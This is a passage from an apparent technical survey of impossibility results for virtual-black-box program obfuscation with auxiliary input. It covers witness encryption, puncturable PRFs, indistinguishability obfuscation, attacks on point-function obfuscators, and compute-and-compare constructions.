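Witness encryption guarantees that b is hidden only when the puzzle has no witness, and the real puzzle has one. The swap to Y gets around this gap. If S could learn b from the encryption in the real case, it would also have to do so after the swap, when there is almost certainly no witness and the encryption hides b. The swap has to change both the puzzle and the black box. If only the puzzle changed, S could query an input in I and see that the answer did not match the puzzle's list.

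Kalai's proof also reaches a point where the lock has no key, but it then relies on full VBB obfuscation of the lock. The 2014 proof needs only that a lock without a key hides its bit, so it could replace the either/or result with a definite theorem under one assumption.

The proof assumes nothing about O except that its output is correct and at most m bits long, so it applies even to an obfuscator with unlimited computing time. A single lock also defeats every obfuscator whose output is at most m bits long, and the lock can be made before C is obfuscated.

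### Hiding a fact about the program in the lock

In Theorem 4.1, b is a coin toss independent of C. Learning b still counts as a violation because the definition covers any yes/no fact about C and z together. But someone who wants to protect a program may not care whether an attacker can learn an unrelated coin toss.

Remark 4.6 of Bitansky and colleagues gives a more worrying version of the result. Instead of a coin toss, the auxiliary input z = Enc_x(π(C)) encrypts π(C), which can be any yes/no fact about C that no efficient algorithm can learn from queries. An attacker with z and O(C) learns π(C), but a simulator with z and query access to C does not.

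For example, suppose half of the programs in a PRF family have a back door and output their key on one secret 128-bit input. A user who can only make queries has a negligible chance of hitting that input, so queries do not reveal whether a particular program has the back door. With the right auxiliary input, however, anyone who holds the obfuscated program can find out.

The remark has no separate proof, but one follows from the argument above. Someone with query access can compute x, encrypt 0 and 1 to it as often as they like, and measure whether a simulator S behaves differently on the two kinds of encryption. If S behaved differently for a noticeable share of the programs, this test would distinguish real outputs from substitutes, since S cannot behave differently when the puzzle has no witness. So for nearly all C, S behaves about the same on Enc_x(π(C)) as on Enc_x(0), which anyone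 can make from queries alone. If S could learn π(C) from the lock, someone could therefore learn it from queries alone, which is impossible by assumption.

The second part of the remark concerns attackers with no separate auxiliary input, whose code can contain the string Enc_x(π(C)) instead. This does not rule out the original 2001 definition, because the simulator for such an attacker can have π(C) written into it. A universal simulator must be the same for every attacker, so it has no π(C) written into it and cannot decrypt the string in the attacker's code. If witness encryption exists, VBB obfuscation with a universal simulator therefore cannot hide any such fact about a program with super-polynomial pseudo-entropy.

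These results are limited because somebody has to make the lock. For a lock with a random bit, the maker needs only C's outputs on I, which they can get by querying C. To lock up π(C), the maker must also know π(C), for example because they wrote the program or have seen its original code. In the back-door example, the holder of O(C) learns about the back door only because someone who already knew about it put the answer into z.

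The holder of O(C) could also make a lock alone, since O(C) gives all the outputs on I, but they could only put in a bit they already know. Neither Theorem 4.1 nor Remark 4.6 gives them a way to extract a secret that nobody else has put into the auxiliary input.

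## Auxiliary input fixed before the program is chosen

In the previous section, every lock contained the hidden program's outputs on the list I, so making the lock required access to that program. Independent auxiliary input rules out such a lock because z is fixed before C is drawn. The string z may still depend on the list I and the maximum length m of an obfuscated program, since neither depends on C.

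A string z that has nothing to do with C can help an attacker only if someone else made z and neither the attacker nor the simulator can extract its secret. Kalai asks in her thesis why such a string would help at all, since the attacker could apparently have made a similar one alone. She uses the example of Bob, who holds one signing program from Alice and another from Carol. Her answer is that the leaked bit depends on both programs. Whoever makes z knows its secret and can compute the bit by querying C, so making z gives the attacker no advantage over a simulator.

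### Programs that ask for a witness

The 2005 theorem on independent auxiliary input covers programs that answer only users who can solve a puzzle. Take a family of circuits C and a language L in NP, meaning a type of puzzle whose solutions (witnesses) are easy to check. Goldwasser and Kalai define the NP-filter function of C and L as

$$C^{L}(x,w) = \begin{cases} C(x) & \text{if } w \text{ is a witness for } x,\\ \bot & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

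where ⊥ is an error mark. A point-filter function hides a single bit behind one public puzzle. An NP-filter function hides a whole function, and the user may choose any puzzle x and receive C(x) by supplying a witness for it.

Goldwasser and Kalai illustrate the definition with an authority that issues certificates. A user's public identity is a pair of numbers (N, y), and only the legitimate user knows a square root of y modulo N. The authority signs (N, y) for anyone who presents the square root.

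Their Theorem 8 states that no obfuscator for the filter functions C^L withstands independent auxiliary input if three conditions hold:

1. L is NP-complete.
2. The family is strongly unpredictable. For every x and a randomly drawn C, an efficient algorithm that may query C everywhere except at x has only a negligible chance of guessing C(x).
3. The family has super-polynomial pseudo-entropy on inputs in L. The list I must therefore consist of puzzles that have witnesses, since C^L returns nothing useful on the others.

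The certificate example fails the first condition because finding a square root modulo N is almost certainly not NP-complete. A program that signs a logical formula for anyone who supplies a satisfying assignment meets the condition.

Pseudorandom functions (PRFs), randomised signing programs and encryption programs from Goldwasser and Kalai's earlier list meet the other two conditions, provided their outputs are long. A PRF with 128-bit outputs is strongly unpredictable, but one with one-bit outputs is not, because a guess is right half the time. The second condition does not imply the third, because an unpredictable function's outputs may still be easy to verify.

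### A second program as auxiliary input

The auxiliary input z in Theorem 8 consists mainly of another obfuscated program from the same kind of family. Suppose Carol gives Bob an obfuscated program that signs a formula with her key if the user supplies a satisfying assignment. Alice has already given Bob an obfuscated program that does the same with her own, unrelated key. Carol's program is C^L, the one under attack. The auxiliary input z contains Alice's program, the list I of formulas, and a satisfying assignment for each formula.

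1. He runs Carol's program on the formulas in I with their assignments and collects her signatures.
2. He writes a new formula x\* that has a satisfying assignment exactly when some program of at most m bits produces those signatures on I. This is possible because satisfiability is NP-complete.
3. Carol's obfuscated program is itself such a program, so he translates its code into an assignment that satisfies x\*.
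4. He gives x\* and this assignment to Alice's program and receives Alice's signature on x\*.

The formula x\* depends on Carol's key, but z does not contain it. Alice's program must accept longer formulas than Carol's does, because x\* encodes the whole list I and all the signatures on it. In Kalai's proof, Alice's circuit K therefore comes from the same family at a larger input length.

Someone who can only query Carol's program can also collect the signatures and write down x\*, but has no assignment that satisfies it. The full proof, which the 2005 paper omits and Kalai's thesis supplies, shows that this is a real obstacle to obtaining K(x\*). Suppose that the obfuscator O withstands independent auxiliary input, but some simulator can still obtain K(x\*) with noticeable probability from z and queries to Carol's program.

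1. As in the proof of Theorem 10, replace Carol's signatures on I with substitutes Y whose min-entropy exceeds m + n, and give the simulator the code of C. It must still succeed about as often, with x\* now the formula for Y.
2. The simulator is now an attacker on Alice's obfuscated program. Its other information is C, I, the assignments and Y, none of which depends on K. Since O withstands independent auxiliary input, some algorithm that can only query Alice's program obtains K(x\*) at least half as often.
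3. Because the family is strongly unpredictable, the algorithm can obtain K(x\*) only by submitting x\* with a satisfying assignment. That assignment translates back into a program of at most m bits that outputs Y on I. By the counting argument, such a program exists with probability at most 2^-n.

The last step contradicts the assumption that the simulator succeeds with noticeable probability.

K(x\*) is a long string, but the VBB definition protects only yes/no facts. Kalai therefore adds a random string r to z and asks for the parity of the bits of K(x\*) that r selects. By the Goldreich–Levin theorem, one could turn any simulator that predicts this parity noticeably better than chance into one that outputs all of K(x\*) with noticeable probability. Bob has K(x\*), so he always gets the parity right.

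### Why Theorem 8 needs no hardness assumption

Theorem 10 has an either/or form because its lock comes from a different family, which may be impossible to obfuscate. In Theorem 8, the lock is a filter function from the family under attack, so the proof can protect it with the obfuscator O, which is supposed to work for that family. Either O fails to hide Alice's program and is already insecure, or it hides the program and Bob's attack on Carol's program works.

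Theorem 8 does not assume that one-way functions exist, an assumption Barak and colleagues needed in 2001. If PRFs did not exist, the theorem would cover fewer families but would still be true. Like the proof of Theorem 10, Kalai's proof does assume that reductions between NP problems also translate witnesses.

The main limitation of Theorem 8 is that it requires a filter. An ordinary PRF program returns an output without checking for a witness, so the theorem does not apply to it. The proof needs the filter because Alice's program has to reject x\* from anyone who lacks a short program for C. In 2005, it therefore remained possible that ordinary PRFs could be obfuscated against independent auxiliary input.

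### Puncturable pseudorandom functions

Eight years later, *More on the Impossibility of Virtual-Black-Box Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input* (Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues, 2013) removed the filter but needed an assumption about indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). *The Impossibility of Obfuscation with a Universal Simulator* (Cohn, Goldwasser and Kalai, 2013) had appeared four days earlier, and the two groups merged their work into the seven-author paper of 2014.

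The proof in the merged paper relies on puncturable PRFs. A PRF is puncturable if the owner of a key s can choose one input x\* and make a modified key, called a punctured key, with two properties:

1. The punctured key gives the same output as s on every input except x\*.
2. To someone who holds x\* and the punctured key, the real output at x\* looks like a random value. More precisely, no efficient algorithm can tell the two apart, except with negligible advantage.

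Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali's PRF from the 1980s has this feature, and it is simple enough to show how puncturing works. Their construction uses a generator that stretches a random-looking 128-bit string into two random-looking 128-bit strings. The key s is the label at the top of a binary tree, and applying the generator to any node's label gives the labels of its left and right children. The function's value on an input is the label at the bottom of the path that follows the input's bits down the tree, going left for 0 and right for 1.

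Suppose inputs have three bits and the owner wants to puncture at 010. The path to 010 runs through the nodes 0 and 01. The punctured key consists of the labels beside this path, at nodes 1, 00 and 011. The label at 1 gives the outputs for 100, 101, 110 and 111, the label at 00 gives the outputs for 000 and 001, and the label at 011 is the output for 011. These are all the inputs except 010. To compute the output for 010, one would need the label at 01, at 0 or at the top, and the generator cannot be run backwards to recover them.

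### The program K_s

Bitansky and colleagues show in Theorem 4.2 that, if iO exists for a certain class of programs built from puncturable PRFs, no family with super-polynomial pseudo-entropy can be VBB-obfuscated with independent auxiliary input. Such families include all PRF families, without an added filter.

As in the proof of Theorem 4.1, let O be any candidate obfuscator with outputs of at most m bits, let k be the security parameter, and let I be a list whose substitutes Y have min-entropy at least m + k. Let G be a puncturable PRF that outputs a single bit, and draw a key s for it at random. The program K_s contains s and I. Its input is another program C̃ of m bits, and it works in two steps:

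1. Run C̃ on every input in I, and let x be the list of results.
2. Output the bit G_s(x).

The auxiliary input is z = iO(K_s), an obfuscated version of the program K_s. In the one-megabyte example, K_s takes an 8,000,000-bit program, runs it on 62,501 inputs, feeds the resulting 8,000,128 bits into G_s and returns one bit.

Anyone who knows the family can make z before C is chosen. The same z also works against every C in the family, whereas the witness encryption in Theorem 4.1 works only against the program whose outputs it contains.

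The attacker runs z on the obfuscated program:

$$z(O(C)) = K_s(O(C)) = G_s\big(O(C)(I)\big) = G_s\big(C(I)\big).$$

The first equality holds because iO preserves the function of K_s, and the last because O preserves the function of C. The attacker therefore always outputs the correct bit G_s(C(I)), which is the predicate π(C, z) that no simulator should be able to compute.

The simulator has z and can learn the list C(I) by querying C on all of I. But z accepts only m-bit programs, and C(I) is too long to fit into one. The simulator can run z on other programs, but their lists of outputs on I differ from C(I), and a PRF's output on one list doesn't help predict its output on another.

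If K_s were published without obfuscation, the simulator could read s from the code and apply G_s to the list. The proof has to show that iO prevents this, although iO does not in general guarantee that a program's secrets stay hidden.

### Three experiments

Suppose a simulator S, given z and query access to a random C, outputs G_s(C(I)) with probability 1/2 + ε. The proof changes this experiment twice and shows that neither change noticeably lowers S's success probability.

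1. **The real situation.** The box that S queries contains C, and z is iO(K_s). S is correct if it outputs G_s(C(I)), which it does with probability 1/2 + ε.

2. **Substitute outputs.** The box now contains a copy of C whose outputs on I have been replaced with Y. The string z stays the same, and S is correct if it outputs G_s(Y). Pseudo-entropy justifies this change. If S did noticeably worse, one could tell the two boxes apart by drawing s, computing iO(K_s), querying the box on I, running S and checking its answer. The success rate is therefore still at least 1/2 + ε − ν₁, where ν₁ is negligible.

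3. **A punctured key.** The box still contains the copy with substitutes, and S is still correct if it outputs G_s(Y). But z is now an obfuscated version of another program, K\*, which uses the key punctured at Y and outputs 0 if the list of results equals Y. The counting argument and iO together justify this change. Except with probability 2^-k, no program of m bits outputs Y on I. In that case K\* never reaches the input where its key differs, so it computes exactly the same function as K_s. By the definition of iO, no efficient algorithm can then tell the two obfuscated programs apart, and this remains true if the algorithm has C, Y and G_s(Y) built in. The success rate is still at least 1/2 + ε − ν₁ − ν₂ − 2^-k, with ν₂ negligible.

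With the punctured key in place, S has to predict G_s(Y) from information that does not determine it. The second property of puncturable PRFs says that this bit looks like a coin toss even to someone who has Y and the punctured key. It applies here because Y does not depend on s. S therefore succeeds with probability at most 1/2 + ν₃ for some negligible ν₃, and combining the bounds gives

$$\varepsilon \;\le\; \nu_1 + \nu_2 + \nu_3 + 2^{-k}.$$

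So the simulator does essentially no better than a coin toss.

The order of the changes is essential. If the key were punctured at C(I) in the real situation, K_s and K\* could give different answers on the m-bit input O(C). The step would then fail, because iO guarantees nothing about programs that compute different functions. Once the outputs on I have been replaced by Y, there is almost certainly no m-bit input on which K_s and K\* differ.

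K_s and K\* must also have the same size, since iO's guarantee covers only programs of equal size, so Bitansky and colleagues pad both to a common length before obfuscating. The padding can be large. In the example, K_s stores a 16-byte key, but Y is 8,000,128 bits long, so the tree has that many levels and the punctured key has one 128-bit label for each, about 128 megabytes in total.

The definition requires a simulator to succeed for every fixed z, while this calculation averages over random choices of z. If a simulator does no better than a coin toss on average, it does no better on at least one z. The attacker is right on every z, so that z is enough to violate the definition.

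As in Theorem 4.1, the obfuscator O may take unlimited time. Goldwasser and Kalai considered only efficient obfuscators in 2005. But the iO algorithm must be efficient, because the test in the second experiment runs it.

### What the attacker learns

The attacker learns one bit, G_s(C(I)), which is a pseudorandom function of C's joint outputs on a public list of inputs I. The attack does not reveal C's key or original source code. It also reveals no new output of C, since anyone with query access can collect the list C(I).

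The simulator lacks only the key s. Theorem 4.2 does not rule out obfuscation under the original 2001 definition, because that definition allows the simulator to have s written into it.

The bit has one conceivable use, as evidence of possession. If the person who made z keeps s and can query C, they can ask someone else for G_s(C(I)) and check the answer. Repeating this with 128 independently chosen keys would make a lucky guess practically impossible, so correct answers would show that the other person has more than query access to C.

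For the owner of C, this is a much smaller loss than in the dependent case, where the lock could contain a hidden fact such as whether C has a back door. An independent z cannot contain such a fact, because z is fixed before C is chosen. Theorem 4.2 shows that every obfuscator for a PRF family fails the VBB definition, but some may still keep the PRF's key hidden.

As in the dependent case, the theorem has a version without auxiliary input, in which the attacker's code contains z. Under the same iO assumption, no family with super-polynomial pseudo-entropy has a VBB obfuscator with a universal simulator, even if the simulator only has to succeed for a randomly drawn C.

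### The 2005 and 2014 results compared

The table lists the results by type of auxiliary input. "High pseudo-entropy" means super-polynomial pseudo-entropy. The table's only positive result is for point functions, such as the password checker.

| Result | Auxiliary input | Function family | Assumption | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and Kalai, Theorem 8 | Independent | NP-filter functions of strongly unpredictable families with high pseudo-entropy on an NP-complete language | None | Cannot be obfuscated |
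| Goldwasser and Kalai, Theorem 10 | Dependent | Families with high pseudo-entropy; point-filter functions of NP-complete languages | None | At least one of the two kinds cannot be obfuscated |
| Goldwasser and Kalai, Theorem 11 | Dependent | Decryption programs; point-filter functions of NP-complete languages | None | At least one of the two kinds cannot be obfuscated |
| Goldwasser and Kalai, Theorem 14 | Independent | Point functions | An obfuscator that is secure without auxiliary input | The same obfuscator is secure with independent auxiliary input |
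| Bitansky and colleagues, Theorem 4.1 | Dependent | All families with high pseudo-entropy | Witness encryption for an NP-complete language | Cannot be obfuscated |
| Bitansky and colleagues, Theorem 4.2 | Independent | All families with high pseudo-entropy | iO for programs built from puncturable PRFs | Cannot be obfuscated |
| Bitansky and colleagues, Corollary 4.3 | None, but a universal simulator | All families with high pseudo-entropy | Witness encryption for an NP-complete language | Cannot be obfuscated so that simulation works for every circuit |
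| Bitansky and colleagues, Corollary 4.4 | None, but a universal simulator | All families with high pseudo-entropy | iO for programs built from puncturable PRFs | Cannot be obfuscated, even if simulation need only work for a random circuit |

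## Point functions: which kinds fail and which may survive

Point functions lack pseudo-entropy, so the theorems about pseudo-entropy do not cover them, and they need separate proofs. Whether they can be obfuscated depends on what the function outputs at its secret input x. A one-bit point function, such as the password checker, outputs 1 at x and 0 everywhere else. A multi-bit point function outputs a secret string β at x and a string of zeros everywhere else. For example, a program called a digital locker might release a 128-bit file key to anyone who types the right password.

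### Auxiliary input chosen before the password

Theorem 14 of Goldwasser and Kalai (2005) states that any obfuscator for one-bit point functions that is secure without auxiliary input is also secure with independent auxiliary input. The paper gives no proof, but a short argument shows why the theorem holds.

For a fixed attacker A and string z, let p(x) be the probability that A outputs 1 when given z and the obfuscated checker for password x.

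1. Write z into A. The ordinary definition then supplies a simulator S_z that outputs 1 with probability within some negligible α of p(x), for every x.
2. Suppose S_z makes at most q guesses at the password. For a random x, the chance that any guess is right is at most q/2^n. Otherwise every answer is 0, and S_z behaves the same way whatever x is. On average, p(x) is therefore within α + q/2^n of one fixed number.
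3. A's output thus has almost nothing to do with x. A new simulator can pick a random password x′, obfuscate the checker for x′ itself, and run A on the result together with z. Its answer is correct as often as A's answer on the real program, up to a difference of at most 2(α + q/2^n).

Writing z into the attacker causes no problem here, because S_z appears only in the analysis and the new simulator never runs it. The argument also works for multi-bit point functions with a random x, if there is an obfuscator for them that is secure without auxiliary input.

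In 1997 Canetti suggested an application that relies on this property. A signer wants to sign a message m so that anyone who already knows m can check the signature, but other people learn nothing about m from it. The signer obfuscates the point function with secret input m, signs the obfuscated program, and publishes the program and the signature. Someone who knows m checks that the program outputs 1 on m and that the signature on the program is valid. Once the signer has signed two messages, an outsider has two obfuscated programs, and each is auxiliary input for the other. Theorem 14 covers this case if the messages are random and independent, but not if the second is a corrected draft of the first.

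### An attack on Wee's scheme

Theorem 14 does not apply if the auxiliary input z may depend on the point x. Goldwasser and Kalai describe a dependent auxiliary input that, under an extra assumption, breaks Wee's 2005 obfuscator for one-bit point functions.

Wee's scheme uses a fixed permutation g of the n-bit strings that is easy to compute and extremely hard to invert. To obfuscate the checker for x, choose 3n random n-bit strings τ₁, …, τ₃ₙ and publish each of them with one bit:

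$$b_i = \langle g^{\,i-1}(x), \tau_i \rangle.$$

Here g^{i−1} means g applied i − 1 times, and ⟨a, τ⟩ is the parity of the bits of a at the positions where τ has a 1. To check a guess y, the program computes the same 3n bits from y and accepts if they all match. A wrong guess matches each bit with probability 1/2, so it matches all of them with probability 2^-3n. There are fewer than 2^n wrong guesses, so the probability that the program would accept any of them is below 2^-2n.

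For the auxiliary input, choose a random n-bit string R and let

$$z = \big(x \oplus R,\; g(x) \oplus R,\; \dots,\; g^{\,3n-1}(x) \oplus R\big),$$

where ⊕ is the bitwise XOR. Each entry hides one of the strings that Wee's scheme uses, but R is the same in every entry. The parity of an XOR is the XOR of the parities, so an attacker who has both z and the obfuscated program can compute

$$\langle z_i, \tau_i \rangle \oplus b_i = \langle R, \tau_i \rangle.$$

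The right-hand side is linear in the bits of R, and the attacker knows every τᵢ. The resulting 3n equations determine the n bits of R except with probability below 2^-2n. The attacker then XORs R with the first entry of z to get x.

For a 3-bit example, let x = 101, g(101) = 110, g(110) = 001 and R = 011. The full scheme publishes nine bits, but this example needs only three.

| i | Hidden string | Entry zᵢ | Published τᵢ | Published bᵢ | ⟨zᵢ, τᵢ⟩ ⊕ bᵢ | Equation |
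|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 110 | 100 | 1 | 1 ⊕ 1 = 0 | R₁ = 0 |
| 2 | 110 | 101 | 110 | 0 | 1 ⊕ 0 = 1 | R₁ ⊕ R₂ = 1 |
| 3 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 1 | 1 ⊕ 1 = 0 | R₂ ⊕ R₃ = 0 |

The equations give R = 011, and 110 ⊕ 011 = 101, which is the password.

A simulator has z and can submit guesses to the checker, but the guesses don't help. Anyone with z can already test a guess y by computing R = y ⊕ z₁ and seeing whether the other entries fit. A simulator that found x would therefore have inverted the function that turns x and R into z. Goldwasser and Kalai assume that no efficient algorithm can do this, except with negligible probability. That is a separate assumption about g, and they give only a sketch of the proof. (For 3-bit strings the assumption is false, since one can try all eight.)

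The attack breaks Wee's scheme but does not show that one-bit point functions are impossible to obfuscate. According to Bellare and Stepanovs (2016), in *Point-Function Obfuscation*, Bitansky and Paneth repaired the scheme by replacing its fixed permutation with one that the obfuscator picks from a large family each time. Whoever makes z then doesn't know which permutation the obfuscator will pick. Under a strong new assumption about the family, Bitansky and Paneth proved the new scheme secure for every z from which x is hard to compute.

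### The pair of programs from 2001

For multi-bit point functions, there is an attack that works on every scheme. It descends from the pair of programs with which Barak and colleagues began their 2001 proof. Draw two random n-bit strings x and β, and let

$$P_{x,\beta}(y) = \begin{cases} \beta & \text{if } y = x,\\ 0^n & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad D_{x,\beta}(C') = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } C'(x) = \beta,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

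P is a multi-bit point function. D takes the code of a program C′, runs it on x and checks the result. Anyone who holds a program for P and a program for D can run D's program on P's program and get 1. The same test gives 0 on a program Z that always outputs zeros.

Someone who can only query the two functions gets zeros from both P and Z unless they query x, and gets 0 from D unless they submit a program that outputs β on x. With 128-bit strings, both are extremely unlikely, so they cannot tell P from Z.

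A circuit D reads inputs of a fixed length, and an obfuscator may turn P into a program too long for D to read. Barak and colleagues needed one family of functions that would defeat every obfuscator, so they had the holder of the obfuscated code work through P one gate at a time. Their combined function can evaluate P, output an encryption of x, apply a single gate to encrypted bits, and check whether a ciphertext decrypts to β. The holder splits the code into gates, runs it on the encrypted x, and ends with an encryption of β.

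Auxiliary input removes the length problem, because the maker of z knows the maximum length m of an obfuscated program and can make D large enough to read any program up to that length. But D's code contains x and β, so z has to contain an obfuscated version of D.

### Compute-and-compare programs

D is a compute-and-compare program, a type of program that cryptographers know how to obfuscate. Such a program contains a function f and a target string y, and on input w it outputs 1 if f(w) = y and 0 otherwise. In D, f runs the submitted program on x, and the target is β. If f leaves its input unchanged, a compute-and-compare program is a one-bit point function with secret input y.

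*Obfuscating Compute-and-Compare Programs under LWE* (Wichs and Zirdelis, 2017) showed how to obfuscate these programs. Goyal, Koppula and Waters independently did the same and called the result lockable obfuscation. Both constructions assume that learning with errors (LWE) is hard. LWE is the problem of solving a system of linear equations when each equation has a small random error. No known algorithm solves it efficiently, even on a quantum computer, although the system would be as easy to solve as the one for R above if it had no errors.

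The guarantee requires the target y to have enough pseudo-entropy given f, meaning that someone who knows f still cannot tell y from a string with high min-entropy. The obfuscated program then looks like a dummy program made without knowledge of f or y. The guarantee extends to dependent auxiliary input, provided y keeps its pseudo-entropy given that input as well.

The condition is needed because an obfuscated D with a short target β would reveal x, however well the obfuscator works. If β had only ten bits, anyone could find it by submitting up to 1,024 programs, one for each ten-bit string, that ignore their input and output that string, until D output 1. They could then submit a program that outputs β if the first bit of its input is 1 and a different string otherwise. D runs this program on x, so its answer is the first bit of x. If x were a 128-bit password, 127 more programs of this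 kind would give the remaining bits.

### The attack on multi-bit point functions

With a 128-bit β, an obfuscated D is enough to defeat any obfuscator that produces ordinary programs. *Impossibility of Quantum Virtual Black-Box Obfuscation of Classical Circuits* (Alagic, Brakerski and colleagues, 2020) splits D's work between an encryption scheme and a smaller compute-and-compare program. This version also covers obfuscators that output a quantum state, which D cannot take as input.

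The encryption scheme is fully homomorphic. Anyone with the public key pk can take an encryption of a string a and any program F, and compute an encryption of F(a) without learning a or F(a). The auxiliary input z has three parts:

- the public key pk;
- an encryption of x;
- an obfuscated compute-and-compare program L, which decrypts its input with the secret key sk and outputs 1 if the result is β.

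The hidden program is either P_{x,β} or the all-zero function Z, and z has the same form in both cases. The attacker has z and the obfuscated program.

1. The attacker runs the obfuscated program on the encryption of x, using pk. The result is an encryption of β if the hidden program is P_{x,β}, and an encryption of zeros if it is Z.
2. The attacker feeds this ciphertext to L, which outputs 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

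The simulator has z and can query the hidden function. It must query x to tell the two cases apart, because P_{x,β} and Z agree on every other input. Three steps show that it almost never queries x.

1. Let the simulator query Z. Until it submits x, its view is the same as with P_{x,β}, so it is enough to bound the chance that it submits x in this setting.
2. The string β now appears only as the target inside L. It is random and independent of pk, sk and the encryption of x, so the entropy condition holds. One can therefore replace L with a dummy program that contains neither sk nor β, and no efficient algorithm notices.
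3. The only remaining trace of x is its encryption, and nothing that the simulator holds contains the secret key. Finding x would mean breaking the encryption.

The simulator therefore outputs 1 with almost the same probability in both cases. The attacker outputs 1 almost always in one case and almost never in the other, so no simulator can match it. This gap is so wide that the proof rules out even obfuscators whose error probabilities for computing the function and for hiding it add up to slightly less than 1/2.

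In step 1, the attacker has the code and can run the code on an encrypted input that it cannot read. The simulator can only query a box that accepts unencrypted inputs.

Leaking this one bit already violates the VBB definition, but the attacker can recover all of x and β. Let F be the program that outputs zeros if the first bit of its input w is 0, and otherwise runs the obfuscated code on w. Running F on the encryption of x and feeding the result to L gives the first bit of x. The attacker repeats this for the other bits, then runs the obfuscated code on x to get β. This is far worse for the owner than the leak of a pseudorandom bit that occurs with independent auxiliary input. As with the earlier locks, however, someone who already knows x and β has to make z.

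Alagic and colleagues then removed the auxiliary input by building it into the hidden program, which outputs it on request. Length is again the difficulty, since pk has to grow with the depth of the computation the attacker runs under encryption, and that depth depends on the obfuscator. Their program therefore outputs pk in small blocks, as many as the user requests. If a particular variant of LWE is hard for quantum computers, no VBB obfuscator works for all classical circuits, even if the obfuscator can output quantum states. They concede that these larger programs are somewhat contrived, like those of 2001.

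### What the theorems cover

Alagic and colleagues refer only to "classical point functions" in their abstract, but their theorem concerns multi-bit point functions together with the all-zero function. It doesn't apply to the password checker.

Brzuska and Mittelbach had already reached a similar conclusion in 2014. According to Bellare and Stepanovs, they showed that if indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exists, no obfuscator for multi-bit point functions is secure against every auxiliary input from which x is hard to compute. That auxiliary input may depend on β as well as x. Bellare and Stepanovs add that the result does not rule out such an obfuscator for one-bit point functions.

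A version of D protected by iO shows how such an attack can work. Let G be a generator that stretches a random 128-bit string into a 256-bit string that looks random. The program in z contains x and the string G(β). It runs a submitted program C′ on x and outputs 1 if G(C′(x)) = G(β), and 0 otherwise. Anyone who has the obfuscated point function can submit it and get 1. To show that z hides x, we replace G(β) with a truly random 256-bit string, a change no efficient algorithm can detect. Except with probability at most 2^-128, this string is not an output of G, so the program in z always outputs 0. By iO, no efficient algorithm can then distinguish it from any other program of the same size that always outputs 0, including one that does not contain x.

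These attacks are consistent with the positive result on compute-and-compare programs, which has a multi-bit version. A multi-bit compute-and-compare program outputs a message instead of 1 when f(w) equals the target. If f leaves its input unchanged, this is a multi-bit point function with target x and message β, and Wichs and Zirdelis's method obfuscates it even with some dependent auxiliary input. But the method requires x to keep its pseudo-entropy given both z and β, which fails for the z used in the attack. Anyone who knows β can turn the encryption of x into an encryption of β or of zeros, depending on the first bit of x, and L reveals which.

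### Why the attack misses one-bit point functions

A one-bit point function outputs 1 at x and 0 everywhere else, so its output at x is not secret. A program in the auxiliary input z could still test whether a submitted program outputs 1 on x, but the program that always outputs 1 passes this test. Submitting a program that outputs 1 only on strings beginning with 1 reveals the first bit of x, and submitting one such program for each position reveals all of x. The simulator can submit the same programs, so the attacker gains nothing from having the obfuscated code.

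Also requiring the output 0 on, say, 1,000 hidden random strings would make the test harder. But a program that outputs 1 on a randomly chosen thousandth of all strings passes about once in 2,700 tries, and each success cuts the number of possible passwords by a factor of 1,000. This shows only that this attack depends on a long, unguessable output, not that one-bit point functions are safe.

A multi-bit obfuscator can be assembled from one-bit ones, but the result may not be secure. To hide the string β behind the password x, the scheme obfuscates one checker for each bit of β, using x as its password if the bit is 1 and a random string if it is 0. It also includes a checker for x, so that users can tell whether their password is right. Someone who types x can read β from the answers. The scheme publishes many checkers for the same password, and a one-bit obfuscator is not necessarily secure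 when it is used repeatedly on related inputs. Bellare and Stepanovs note that, if iO exists, no obfuscator for one-bit point functions can withstand auxiliary input when the secret inputs may be related in arbitrary ways.

*On Strong Simulation and Composable Point Obfuscation* (Bitansky and Canetti, 2010) introduced a weaker guarantee, virtual grey-box obfuscation, in which the simulator has unlimited computing time but can still make only polynomially many queries. Under a strong variant of a standard assumption about exponentiation in groups, the paper also gives point-function obfuscators that keep this guarantee when many programs are obfuscated together. This is enough for applications such as encryption that stays secure when part of the key leaks. The attack with L does not violate the guarantee, because a simulator with unlimited time can decrypt x and query it. For the same reason,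 the guarantee gives no protection once z contains an encryption of x.

### One-bit constructions that may survive

Canetti's 1997 construction uses a group in which exponentiation is easy but recovering the exponent is hard. To obfuscate the checker for x, the obfuscator picks a random group element r and publishes r and r^x. The program checks a guess y by computing r^y and comparing it with r^x. In a toy group of the powers of 2 modulo 23, with r = 2 and x = 7, the published pair is (2, 13), because 2^7 = 128 leaves remainder 13. The program rejects the guess 5 because 2^5 = 32 leaves remainder 9.

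The security assumption is that (r, r^x) looks like a pair of random group elements, even to someone who holds auxiliary information z about x, as long as no efficient algorithm can compute x from z. The simulator can compute x from z when that is easy, and otherwise can give the attacker a random pair in place of the real one. Goldwasser and Kalai read Canetti's result as showing that, under this assumption, the scheme withstands dependent auxiliary input, though only with the weaker kind of simulation, which allows a chosen error. Bellare and Stepanovs remark that calling the scheme a "construction" overstates it, since the security claim is essentially the assumption itself.

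Later schemes accept different kinds of auxiliary input. Dodis, Kalai and Lovett based one on a noisy linear algebra problem. Bellare and Stepanovs built one from deterministic public-key encryption, which always encrypts the same message to the same ciphertext under a given key. Their obfuscator creates a fresh key pair, discards the secret key, and stores the public key with the encryption of x. The program encrypts each guess and compares the result with the stored ciphertext.

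| Scheme for one-bit point functions | Assumption | Auxiliary input it withstands |
|---|---|---|
| Canetti | Strong Diffie–Hellman-type assumption with auxiliary input | Any z from which x is hard to compute |
| Wee's scheme as repaired by Bitansky and Paneth | New assumption about a family of permutations | Any z from which x is hard to compute |
| Dodis, Kalai and Lovett | New assumption about noisy linear algebra | z from which x is exponentially hard to compute |
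| Bellare and Stepanovs, from deterministic encryption | LWE, or one of two standard assumptions about groups | z from which x is sub-exponentially hard to compute |
| Wichs and Zirdelis, with f leaving its input unchanged | LWE | z given which x keeps enough pseudo-entropy |

The last row does not cover some leaks of a password's hash. Suppose the owner of a random password x also uses it on another website, and a thief has stolen that site's hash h(x), where h is a one-way permutation. The thief can't compute x from the hash, but can check whether any candidate is x by hashing it. The password therefore has no pseudo-entropy given h(x), so Wichs and Zirdelis's guarantee does not apply. The other four rows cover this case if h is hard enough to invert.

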